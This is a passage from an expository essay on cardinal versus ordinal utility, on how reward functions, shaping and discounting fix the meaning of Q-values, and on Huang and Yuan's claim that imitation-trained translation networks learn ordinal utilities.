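Value can also be measured in money, which already has a unit. If the traveller would pay at most €500 to spend the weekend in Rome instead of at home, and at most €400 to spend it in Paris, then the value of Paris is 80% of the way from that of home to that of Rome. Smith and Dyer price the doctor's cities in a similar way. If she is indifferent between a job in Los Angeles at $100,000 and an equally prestigious one in Ann Arbor at $120,000, after adjusting for living costs, then living in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 a year to her.

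These prices measure how much better the cities are only if an extra dollar is worth the same to her at any salary and the value of a city does not depend on her salary. The second requirement is an example of what decision analysts call difference independence, which means that an improvement in one respect counts the same whatever the person has in other respects. Smith and Dyer regard the first requirement as restrictive. If extra money matters less to the doctor as her salary rises, she will pay more for San Francisco when she earns more, even if the city is no better for her.

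Other goods can take the place of money as the unit. Suppes and Winet suggested measuring how much work a person would do for each exchange. Smith and Dyer use years of life, in an example where this unit gives the wrong midpoint. They imagine a person who values a life, with consumption held constant, at its quality of health multiplied by the square root of its length. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1, and when asked directly which level is halfway between these in value, the person answers 0.6. An analyst could instead look for the level that makes both steps worth the same number of years. Starting from 50 years each time, the person would give up 40 to go from 0.2 to about 0.45, and also 40 to go from 0.45 to 1, so the midpoint measured in years is about 0.45. Difference independence fails here because better health is worth more to someone who will live longer.

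### Why the scales disagree

The traveller ranks the weekends in the same order on all four scales, but the place of Paris varies widely.

| Source of the unit | The traveller's answers or choices | Home | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | Paris is as good as a 70% chance of Rome, otherwise home | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Judged strength | The two steps are equally large | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
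| Choice frequency, by Luce's rule | Paris over home 75% of the time, Rome over Paris 90% | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Willingness to pay | €400 for Paris, €500 for Rome | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |

She hasn't contradicted herself. If the lottery scale measured only how much better Rome is than Paris, she would be indifferent between Paris and a coin flip. She asks for a 70% chance of Rome because she also dislikes risk. Money raises Paris's position for a different reason. She can spare the first €400, but she would have to take another €100 from her rent money. Her choice frequencies reflect how consistent her preferences are, and she can very consistently prefer an option that is only slightly better.

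Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, separate the first two scales with an example about oranges. Someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin flip between eight oranges and none. The flip yields four oranges on average, so economists would ordinarily call this person risk-averse. But suppose that going from none to three is as great an improvement for them as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then worth half as much to them as eight, which is also the expected value of the flip. Their diminishing interest in additional oranges fully explains the indifference, and Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk-neutral. Another person might value every orange equally and be indifferent between the same options out of caution. On a scale from 0 for no oranges to 1 for eight, three oranges have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of 0.5 for both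 people, but measured by strength of preference, their value is 0.5 for the first person and 0.375 for the second.

Baccelli and Mongin, following an argument that Luce and Howard Raiffa made in 1957, explain that utility differences get their meaning only from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which never mention strength of preference. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y. Then u(w) + u(z) > u(x) + u(y), and rearranging gives u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). People thought that lotteries measured strength of preference because this inequality looks like a statement that w is better than x by more than y is better than z, but it only restates the preference between the two lotteries.

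Daniel Ellsberg distinguished the two kinds of measurable utility in 1954. Dyer and Sarin list him among those who reject equating lottery utility with strength of preference because the axioms for strength of preference do not involve risk. William Baumol titled his 1958 paper on the subject "The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal". In a passage that Econlib quotes, he concludes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern index is "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense.

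John Harsanyi disagreed and argued that a person's preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly they feel about the outcomes. Dyer and Sarin report a result, proved by Sarin, that the two scales coincide under a certain condition. The condition is that when a person ranks improvements to what they get if a coin lands heads, the ranking doesn't depend on what they would get if it landed tails. This requirement may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so anyone who relies on it has to defend it separately.

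There is also some experimental evidence against treating the two scales as one. *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* found that subjects' judged values and lottery utilities were not equivalent in a decision that did not involve money. Of five families of curves for converting one into the other, an S-shaped curve fitted best. Adjusting for a constant degree of risk aversion would therefore not have been enough to convert between them.

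These differences affect what we predict the traveller will do. Suppose we offer her a 75% chance of Rome, with home as the alternative, in exchange for Paris. The lottery scale puts Paris at 0.70 and correctly predicts that she will accept, while the money scale puts it at 0.80 and predicts that she will refuse. But a travel agent who wants to know what she would pay to change a Paris ticket for one to Rome should use the money scale, which gives 20% of €500, or €100. The lottery scale would give 30%, or €150, and she would turn that offer down. Anyone who calls a score cardinal must therefore say which of these sources supplies its unit.

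## What a Q-function means when the reward is given

When a designer supplies a reward function, that function sets the unit of value. The Bellman value of an action is an average of returns, so gaps between Bellman values, like gaps on the traveller's lottery scale, determine the odds at which the agent will take a risk. But a program trained on rewards may not learn numbers with this meaning, and may not need them.

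### Expected returns as utilities

In the cake problem, we can treat the returns as the utilities of three possible futures: 1 for eating once and staying well, −1.4 for eating once and falling ill, and 0 for never eating. Eating is then a lottery between staying well and falling ill, and its Bellman value of −0.2 is the lottery's expected utility. Any agent that ranks lotteries over futures by expected utility, with the utilities fixed, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

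We can place abstaining on a scale just as we placed Paris. The agent is indifferent between eating and abstaining if its chance of staying well is 7/12, or about 58%, because 7/12 × 1 − 5/12 × 1.4 = 0. Replacing the three returns with their exponentials would keep the futures in the same order but lower the point of indifference to about 30%, so the agent would eat the cake at the actual chance of 50%.

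Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse how precisely different kinds of data determine a reward function. Preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine the return up to the choice of zero and unit. A ranking of trajectories alone determines less, and they note that it is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

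The reward function also fixes trade-offs over time. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.25 one step later. A designer who chooses the rewards therefore determines which odds and delays the agent will accept for a larger reward, whether or not the rewards match how much better the designer thinks one outcome is than another.

### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

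Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every Bellman value by that number and leaves the best policy unchanged. Doubling the rewards in the cake problem gives values of 0 for abstaining and −0.4 for eating.

Adding the same number to every reward is sure to leave the best action unchanged only if the process never ends or always lasts equally long. In the cake problem, an extra reward of 1 per step raises every Bellman value by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. But suppose an agent can either leave a game for a final reward of 3 or stay in it forever for a reward of 0 per step. It should leave, but if every reward is raised by 1, leaving is worth 4 and staying is worth 5, so it should stay.

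In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a much larger family of harmless changes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the potential of s₁ cancels. The same happens to every later state, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Since that amount doesn't depend on what the agent does, the new Bellman value of each action in a state s is the old one minus Φ(s).

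Designers use shaping to speed up learning, with rewards that *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) calls more "instructive". In the cake problem, suppose each state's potential is its Bellman value, 0 for being well and −3 for being ill. Falling ill now brings an extra immediate penalty of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the reward for each later step of illness is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The average immediate reward for eating is ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 2.4) = −0.2, while abstaining still gives 0, so an agent that looks only one step ahead correctly abstains. With the original rewards, it would eat the cake because eating gives an immediate reward of 1 and abstaining gives 0.

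If a robot earns a bonus for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect bonuses forever by going back and forth. Bonuses based on potentials prevent this. With a potential of 0 far from the goal and 1 near it, stepping closer earns 0.8 and stepping back loses 1, which discounting reduces to 0.8, so the round trip earns nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the steps of a loop can still all carry positive bonuses. With a potential of −5 everywhere, for example, every step earns 1, but no policy gains from looping because every policy receives the same total. If the process can end, the usual safeguard is to give final states a potential of 0. The game that the agent could leave needs this safeguard because a constant bonus of 1 amounts to a potential of −5 everywhere, including after the agent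 has left.

Shaping leaves the gaps between actions in a state unchanged, but it can change comparisons between states arbitrarily. If being well has a potential of 10 and being ill a potential of 0, the Bellman values for the healthy agent become −10 for abstaining and −10.2 for eating, while illness stays at −3. Being ill now has a higher value than being well, but the healthy agent still abstains by the same margin of 0.2. To compare Q-values from different states, we therefore have to know which reward function they belong to.

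Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any other change to the rewards can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. When the environment is known, more changes keep the same actions optimal. Skalse and colleagues characterize all of them, and some produce rewards that look little like the original. In the cake problem, we could give a reward of 0 for abstaining and −1 for eating, ignore illness, and still get the same best policy. But if the chance of falling ill dropped to 10%, eating a single cake would have a value of 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.76 under the original rewards, so the agent should eat. Under the replacement rewards it would still abstain, whereas under scaled or shaped rewards it would correctly eat.

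### Which preferences a reward function can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what conditions someone's preferences must meet for this to be true. They start with preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Four of their axioms are the familiar completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

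These four axioms already guarantee a utility for every history. We could then define the reward for each event as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so the agent would need a complete memory to compute it. The usual reward function is Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step.

A fifth axiom closes the gap. Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same event in front of two futures shrinks the difference between them by a factor that depends only on the event. Suppose the event is a day's wait, the factor is 0.8, and the futures are a good job and a bad one. The person should then be indifferent between these lotteries:

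- a 5/9 chance of the good job after a day's wait, and otherwise the bad job at once;
- a 5/9 chance of the bad job after a day's wait, and otherwise the good job at once.

Waiting multiplies the difference in value between the jobs by 0.8, and 5/9 × 0.8 equals 4/9, so the two lotteries have equal value. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the expected discounted sum of some Markov reward represents them. The discount factor may vary from event to event. The reward is unique except for its unit.

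A common kind of goal fails these conditions. For example, an autonomous taxi might have to earn as much as possible while using no more than 2 units of energy on average. A fast trip earns 10 and uses 3 units, and a slow trip earns 4 and uses 1. The slow trip is better because the fast one exceeds the limit. If each trip instead has a 50% chance of being cancelled, and a cancelled trip earns and uses nothing, then the fast trip earns 5 and uses 1.5 units on average, while the slow trip earns 2 and uses 0.5. The fast trip is now better because both are within the limit, but independence requires the preference to stay the same.

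The taxi's preferences also violate continuity. A coin flip between the fast and slow trips earns 7 and uses exactly 2 units on average, so it beats the slow trip, which beats the fast one. Mixing the coin flip with any chance of the fast trip, however small, pushes average use over the limit and makes the mixture worse than the slow trip. There are therefore no odds at which the mixture and the slow trip are equally good.

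The designer could penalize the taxi for using energy instead of setting a limit. The fast trip is better if the penalty is below 3 per unit, and the slow trip is better if it is above 3. At exactly 3, both trips are worth 1, and so is every mixture of them. The coin flip, which is the best plan under the limit, is then optimal, but so is always driving fast. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals don't fit their account of goals and purposes. One could equally conclude that the reward hypothesis doesn't cover some reasonable goals.

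Dislike of risk can violate the fifth axiom. In another of their examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer scores each policy by its average return minus a large enough multiple of the variance, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. With a penalty of three times the variance, this policy scores 1, while always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The best choice depends on the earlier reward, and a Markov reward on the original states can't reflect that dependence. Adding the earlier reward to the state solves the problem.

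In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) proposes seven axioms for a rational agent's preferences. They include the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank plans for the next step the same way before and after it acts. The resulting utility obeys an equation like Bellman's, except that the discount factor can vary with the state and action and exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less.

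His example is a walker who travels forever along a cliff with three paths. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The walker can jump down but never climb back. Jumping from the middle path to the low one has a utility of 80 if done immediately and 70 if done after one more step. Jumping down twice from the high path has a utility of 70 if done immediately and 60 if done after one more step.

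Suppose we try to fit rewards to these numbers with a fixed discount factor of 0.9. A step along the middle path must have a reward of −2, because −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70, and a step along the high path must have a reward of −3, because −3 + 0.9 × 70 = 60. Staying on the middle path forever would then be worth −20 and staying on the high path −30. The walker prefers the high path to the middle one, so the fitted values reverse this order. Pitis shows that this happens at every fixed discount factor. The supplement to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* removes the conflict by letting the factor vary. With a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 for each step on the high path, staying there is worth 50 and jumping after one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required.

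Pitis also proves that for any fixed discount factor, there is a reward function whose Bellman values match the utility of acting optimally. The fitted rewards above have this property, so a walker that optimizes them goes down to the low path. They mislead only a walker that has to choose among inferior plans, for instance because it never discovers how to jump. So even a Q-function derived from a reward can be right about the best choice but wrong about how the others compare.

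If we only want a reward that produces a particular policy, one is easy to find. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, shows how to construct one for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is 1 for that action and −1 for any other. It therefore penalizes every deviation from the policy equally at the moment it occurs, whether the agent spills some tea or burns down the kitchen.

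Ranking all policies is harder. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani, Williams and colleagues, compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings they can produce. With discounted Markov rewards, a tiny change in a policy can change its value only by a tiny amount. Suppose the objective is the probability that a robot never presses an alarm button. A robot that never presses it scores 1, but one with a 0.1% chance of pressing it at each step will almost certainly press it eventually, so it scores 0. The same is true for any fixed chance above zero. No discounted Markov reward can give all these robots the same value and the robot that never presses the button a higher one. Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that was both easy to optimize and able to express everything the others could.

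### Good choices from wrong numbers

All this concerns the Bellman value as defined, but programs have to estimate it and often do so badly. In an appendix, Huang and Yuan argue that Q-functions learned from rewards often work as ordinal utilities in practice, despite their cardinal definition. They point out that learning with neural networks can fail to converge, and that the networks often produce values that are far from the Bellman values but still support good decisions.

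One source of error is the maximum in the Bellman equation. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent takes an action and moves its estimate of that action's value towards the reward received plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. If the estimates are noisy, the highest one is likely to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so on average it is 0.5 too high.

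*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) mentions this tendency in deep Q-networks, which compute Q-values with a neural network. It describes a common remedy, the double deep Q-network, in which one network picks the next action and another supplies its value. With two independent sets of estimates, the value in the example would average 0, as it should. In practice the networks are not independent, because one is a slightly older copy of the other, so we should expect the remedy to reduce the error rather than remove it.

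Overestimation alone doesn't make a Q-function ordinal. If three actions have Bellman values of 10, 8 and 4, a network that gives them 110, 108 and 104 is badly wrong about returns but preserves the ratio of the gaps. Its values are still a cardinal utility for the choice, with a different zero. Good play with values far from the Bellman values is compatible with either an ordinal or a cardinal reading, so to support Huang and Yuan's claim, we would need networks that also distort the gaps and still choose well.

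Research on the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, supports their claim better. Bellemare and colleagues deliberately distorted the gaps, widening the one in the cake problem from 0.2 to 0.33, and the best action still had the highest value. With a gap of 0.2, errors of less than 0.1 in each value can't reverse the choice, and widening the gap to 0.33 raises that limit to 0.165. An agent that only has to pick an action evidently doesn't need the correct gaps.

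But their method leaves the highest number in each state equal to its Bellman value, because the Bellman equation uses only the highest number in the next state to compute the values of earlier actions. The other numbers can be anything below it without affecting those values.

### What training does with the numbers

To see what happens if the highest numbers are wrong, suppose the weekend utilities of 3, 2 and 0 are now the highest Q-values in three states. In the states worth 3 and 2, the other action is worth 1. The state worth 0 offers only one action. One step earlier, the agent chooses between a safe action that leads to the state worth 2 and a risky one that leads with equal probability to the state worth 3 or the state worth 0. Neither action brings an immediate reward.

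| Next-state values | Safe action | Risky action | Choice one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | safe |
| 9, 4, 0 (squared) | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 | risky |

Squaring the Q-values in the three later states doesn't change the agent's choices there, so an observer who watched the agent only in those states couldn't tell whether the values had been squared. But if training uses the squared values to compute the earlier ones, the agent learns to take the risk.

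Even when outcomes are certain, the sizes of next-state values matter as well as their order. Suppose one action brings a reward of 2 and leads to a state worth 2, and another brings no reward and leads to a state worth 3. With a discount factor of 1, the totals are 4 and 3. Squaring the next-state values keeps their order but changes the totals to 6 and 9, which reverses the choice. Training adds later values to rewards, so the two have to be in the same unit.

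Uneven overestimation does similar damage. Suppose an agent can enter a corridor with one action worth 0.5 or a hall with ten actions each worth 0, and every estimate is again equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest of the ten estimates in the hall averages 0.998, while the single estimate in the corridor averages 0.5. The agent therefore learns to enter the hall even though the corridor is better. Its choice of action inside the hall does no harm, because all ten are equally good.

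Zap and colleagues built a version of Q-learning that uses only the rank of rewards, without averaging them. The rewards are tiers such as bad, medium and good. The program tracks how often each action leads to each tier and values an action by its chance of reaching a higher tier than a random alternative, with ties counting as half. It performed about as well as ordinary Q-learning on several standard test problems.

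This rule can lead to different choices than maximizing expected utility. Suppose one treatment always brings a partial recovery, and another cures 60% of patients and kills the rest. The second treatment has the better outcome 60% of the time, so the program chooses it, no matter how much worse death is than partial recovery. Zap and colleagues gave medicine as a case where averaging is inappropriate, because no number of cures should make up for a death. Their program can be set to avoid a tier completely, but ranking the tiers doesn't by itself make it do so.

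The scale of the numbers matters again when an agent starts with scores it acquired another way and then learns from rewards. Earlier we gave the healthy agent in the cake problem the arbitrary scores 100 for abstaining and 7 for eating, and the greedy choice was correct. Suppose the agent now learns from actual rewards, replacing the score of each action it takes with the reward plus 0.8 times the highest score in the next state. It abstains and receives no reward, so the score for abstaining falls to 80, then to 64. The score for eating stays at 7 because the agent has not eaten. After twelve steps the score for abstaining is 6.9, so on the next step the agent eats the cake, which carries an even chance of permanent illness.

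Starting with the correct gap between the two values would not have prevented this. If the agent starts with 100 for abstaining and 99.8 for eating, the gap equals the true one, but abstaining drops to 80 after one step and the agent eats on the next. If it starts from the Bellman values of 0 and −0.2, it never eats. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how adding a constant to every reward has the same effect on learning as starting from Q-values that are too low or too high. For instance, starting 100 too high is equivalent to starting at the right level and subtracting 20 from every reward. Designers sometimes choose high starting values to make an agent try every action, but in the cake problem a single try can do permanent harm.

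## The claim that imitation learning produces an ordinal utility

Demonstrations contain no rewards, so a network trained on them has no expected returns to estimate. In *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks*, Huang and Yuan argue that the logits of such a network are an ordinal utility function, and that training moves this function towards ranking what demonstrators do above what they never do. They reject the usual account, in which the network's softmax output estimates how often a demonstrator would choose each option. Their argument starts from a translation network that works well when it chooses greedily but badly when its outputs are used as probabilities.

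### The translation puzzle

The network has roughly 60 million parameters. Huang and Yuan trained it on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the parameters to make the human translations as probable as possible. At each step of a translation, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including an end-of-sentence token. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

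If these were the probabilities with which people translate, we could sample from them to imitate a human translator, or pick the most probable translation, which should be correct if all the translations people write for a sentence mean the same thing. Huang and Yuan illustrate both uses with a famous photograph of a blue and black dress, which 57% of viewers saw as blue and black and 30% as white and gold. A system that samples answers at these rates is right 57% of the time, as the viewers were, while a system that always gives the most common answer is always right.

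An exact search for the most probable translation takes too long, so translation systems approximate it with beam search. This method keeps a fixed number of partial translations, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy search picks A and finds a translation with probability 0.30. Beam search with a width of two keeps both A and B and finds the translation with probability 0.36. A wider beam usually brings the search closer to the most probable translation.

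Huang and Yuan graded the results with BLEU, which counts the words and short sequences of words that a translation shares with a human reference and penalizes translations that are too short. A translation identical to the reference scores 100.

| Output | BLEU | Average log10 of its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 5.4 | −62.2 |
| Sampled at temperature 0.75 | 18.3 | −13.5 |
| Greedy | 25.6 | −6.3 |
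| Beam of 16 | 27.1 | −5.6 |
| Beam of 1,024 | 8.6 | −4.2 |
| Empty | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| Human translation | 42.4 | −18.4 |

A log10 of −4.3 is a probability of about 1 in 20,000. By these averages, the network assigns an empty translation about 100 trillion times the probability of what the human translator wrote. Sampling produces very poor translations, and so does a thorough search for the most probable one. The same pattern appeared in Chinese–English translation, with a BLEU of 8.3 for sampling, 22.6 for greedy choice and 11.9 for a beam of 1,024. The pattern was weaker for news summarization.

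The human score comes from 500 of the test sentences, each of which had ten human translations. Huang and Yuan compared two translations of the same sentence, drawn at random with replacement. About one pair in ten would have matched a translation with itself, so the true human score is probably somewhat lower.

Greedy choice is hard to justify if the outputs are probabilities, because it picks the most probable next token without regard to what can follow. It is the normal procedure with a Q-function, since a good Q-function already accounts for later consequences. Huang and Yuan therefore propose to read the logits as Q-values, which leaves the greedy choices unchanged. They still have to explain why maximum likelihood, which does not involve utility, would produce a good Q-function.

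### Likelihood training as an update to scores

For one demonstrated token, maximum likelihood moves the network's parameters in this direction:

gradient of Q(demonstrated token) − weighted average of the gradients of Q(a), over all tokens a

The gradient of a score shows how the score responds to a small change in each parameter, and the weights are the softmax probabilities. As in behaviour cloning, the update pushes the demonstrated token's logit up and the other logits down.

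Huang and Yuan then make a move that they themselves call "wrong". They treat the weights as if they were constants, which lets them read the whole expression as the gradient of a single quantity:

J = Q(demonstrated token) − weighted average of Q(a), over all tokens a

They call this the MABE objective, for maximum advantage over Boltzmann exploration. Boltzmann exploration means drawing an action from the softmax probabilities, so J is the demonstrated token's score minus the average score of a token drawn this way. Increasing J trains the model to score demonstrated choices above its own random ones, which sounds much more like learning a utility than estimating a probability.

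This step is wrong because changing the scores also changes the weights. Huang and Yuan show that the likelihood gradient equals the true gradient of J plus an error term. The error is a covariance that measures whether the tokens with high scores are also the ones whose scores respond most to a given parameter. They expect it to matter little in a network with millions of parameters, because any single parameter is unlikely to affect tokens in a pattern that closely follows their scores.

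The covariance matters a good deal when there are only two options and each logit has its own parameter. Suppose the logits are 4 and 2 and the demonstrator always chooses the first option. The maximum likelihood gradient for the first logit is 0.12, so maximum likelihood raises that logit, and it would keep widening the gap forever. The gradient of J for the same logit is -0.09, which lowers it, because J is highest when the two logits are 1.28 apart.

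To find out whether the covariance matters in real networks, Huang and Yuan trained variants called MABE(λ), which add λ times the covariance to the gradient of J. A λ of 1 gives maximum likelihood and a λ of 0 gives pure MABE. They tried −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on all three tasks and had every network choose greedily. After the full training run, the five German networks scored between 25.2 and 25.5 BLEU and the five Chinese–English networks between 22.1 and 23.3. The five summarization networks scored between 28.1 and 29.4 on ROUGE, a similar overlap measure. Pure MABE did slightly better than maximum likelihood on each task. Huang and Yuan conclude that maximum likelihood is a mildly disturbed form of utility learning.

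The MABE objective also appears in Huang's earlier imitation algorithm LAMIN1, which was derived from the Bellman equation. If the demonstrator acts optimally, the quantity to minimize reduces to a sum of shortfalls, one for each demonstrated action. Each shortfall is the highest score in that state minus the score of the demonstrated action. A network could make every shortfall zero by giving all actions the same score, so LAMIN1 replaces the highest score with a softmax-weighted average at a chosen temperature. At temperature 1, the shortfall for one decision is J with its sign reversed, so minimizing the shortfall maximizes J.

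In English–German translation, a LAMIN1 network scored 27.4 when choosing greedily and 28.7 with beam search, while behaviour cloning with sampled outputs scored only 13.4. Huang presents this gap as evidence against learning a policy directly, but it is due more to sampling than to what the network learned. Behaviour cloning is maximum likelihood training, and Huang and Yuan found that a network trained this way does well when it chooses greedily.

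### The optimum and the dual probabilities

Huang and Yuan next ask which scores make J as large as possible. Their Theorem 2 covers a single decision among a fixed set of actions, each with its own freely adjustable score. Let q(a) be the score of action a, p(a) its softmax probability, and m the average score weighted by those probabilities. At the maximum of J, every action satisfies

p(a) × (1 + q(a) − m) = the frequency with which demonstrators choose a

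For an action that nobody demonstrates, the right-hand side is zero. A softmax probability is never zero, so the bracket must be zero and the action's score must be exactly 1 below the average. Since undemonstrated actions score below the average, some demonstrated action must score above it. The highest-scoring demonstrated action therefore scores more than 1 above every undemonstrated action, and a greedy agent will choose a demonstrated action.

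Huang and Yuan call the resulting Q-function optimal in the sense that a demonstrated action scores highest. The standard is low, because every demonstrated action counts as desired, including a mistranslation that one translator in a thousand produced. Meeting it is also no reason to prefer MABE to maximum likelihood, which drives the scores of undemonstrated actions down without limit and so gives a demonstrated action the highest score too.

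The theorem is restricted to a single decision, but its argument can extend to whole translations when the source sentence is in the training data. If the greedy token is always one that some translator wrote after the same text, then the extended text also occurs in the data, and the argument applies again at the next step. The finished sentence is then a translation that someone produced. With a new source sentence, there are no frequencies for the equation to match, so the network has to generalize from similar sentences. Every test sentence requires this generalization, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

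The equation can also be used in reverse to estimate how often demonstrators choose each action, by evaluating its left-hand side with a network's scores. Huang and Yuan call these estimates dual probabilities. They set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1, because real networks never reach the exact maximum.

Sampling from the dual probabilities raised the German BLEU score from 5.4 to 20.0 and the Chinese–English score from 8.3 to 17.7. With a beam of 1,024, the German score rose from 8.6 to 25.9. The empty translation had a dual probability of zero for 2,736 of the 2,737 German test sentences.

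The dual probabilities also assigned zero probability to 2,614 of the 2,737 human translations. Huang and Yuan explain that one token with zero probability makes a whole sentence impossible, and they attribute this to the fragility of probability-based methods in general. But a model that rules out 96% of the human translations can hardly be an accurate account of how people translate. Its samples may be better because it removes unlikely tokens. The formula gives zero to any token that scores more than 1 below the average, and lowering the temperature to 0.75, which also suppresses unlikely tokens, had already raised the score for sampling to 18.3. The dual probabilities do have the advantage of needing no tuning.

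### The same ranking with different gaps

An ordinal utility keeps its meaning under any order-preserving transformation. To check whether the learned scores are ordinal, suppose demonstrators choose among three actions with frequencies 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

Maximum likelihood fits the softmax probabilities to these frequencies as closely as possible. The gap between the first two scores is the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or 0.85, and the third score decreases without bound. MABE gives scores of 0.33, −0.11 and −1 relative to their weighted average, so the first two are 0.44 apart. The softmax probabilities of these scores are 0.525, 0.337 and 0.138. Multiplying them by 1.334, 0.890 and 0, as the equation requires, gives back the frequencies 0.70, 0.30 and 0.

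The other members of the MABE(λ) family can be solved the same way after multiplying q(a) − m in the equation by 1 − λ. The table lists the results alongside the greedy scores of the German translation networks.

| λ | Gap between the first two scores in the example | Greedy BLEU of the translation network |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 25.2 |
| −1 | 0.32 | 25.5 |
| 0 (MABE) | 0.44 | 25.5 |
| 1 (maximum likelihood) | 0.85 | 25.3 |
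| 2 | 2.18 | 25.2 |

Every rule ranks the three actions in the same order, but the gap between the first two varies almost ninefold. Greedy translation depends only on which token ranks first, so nearly equal BLEU scores show that the five training rules are about equally good at ranking the right token first, even though they produce very different gaps in a simple case. This supports the ordinal reading as an account of greedy choice, but the scores don't show that the five networks learned similar numbers.

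Huang and Yuan call the utility ordinal, but that reading is much less convincing as an account of training, because their dual probabilities and their theorem both depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling the three MABE scores preserves their order and the ratios of the gaps, but it changes the dual probabilities from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.87 and 0.13, and the scores no longer maximize J. Halving the scores would shrink the winner's lead over the undemonstrated action from 1.33 to 0.67, below the margin of 1 in Theorem 2.

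Maximum likelihood is just as sensitive to gaps between scores. Suppose the data contain ten demonstrations, seven of the first action and three of the second. Doubling the gap from 0.85 to 1.69 changes the softmax probabilities to 0.845 and 0.155, which makes the data about half as probable. Further training would therefore undo the change. If the scores were only an ordinal utility, the doubling would not matter, because both sets of scores rank the actions the same way.

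Demonstrations determine the differences between scores within a context, but a separate constant can be added to all the scores in each context without changing the likelihood. For example, adding 10 to every score in one context multiplies all the exponentials by the same number, which cancels when the softmax function divides by their sum. The probabilities stay the same, so no amount of data can determine the constant. J also stays the same, because the constant raises the demonstrated token's score and the average equally.

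Within a context, the learned scores are therefore more than ordinal. They are even more tightly fixed than a cardinal utility, whose unit we can choose freely. Under maximum likelihood, the gap between two options' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a demonstrator picks one over the other, the same scale that Luce's rule produced for the traveller's choices. The gap doesn't measure how much better one option is than the other. It is 0.85 if 70% of translators write "Sofa" and 30% write "Couch", both of which are correct German for the same piece of furniture, and it is also 0.85 if 70% write the right word and 30% write a wrong one.

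In LAMIN1, the experimenter sets the unit by choosing the temperature. If demonstrators always choose the first of two options, the best gap between their values is 1.28 at temperature 1 and 0.0128 at temperature 0.01. Huang trained translation networks at both temperatures and found only small differences in translation quality with greedy decoding.

Even the order of the scores may not reflect quality. Suppose a word has five equally good translations, each used by 14% of translators, and the remaining 30% make the same mistake. Both maximum likelihood and MABE rank the mistake first because it is the most frequent choice. A greedy system would make that mistake every time, although most translators got the word right. The scores are a utility for good translation only if demonstrators choose better options more often, and the training procedure can't check whether they do.

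### Whether the puzzle rules out probabilities

Huang and Yuan gave up the probabilistic reading mainly because sampling failed and so did searching for the most probable translation. The two failures may have different causes.

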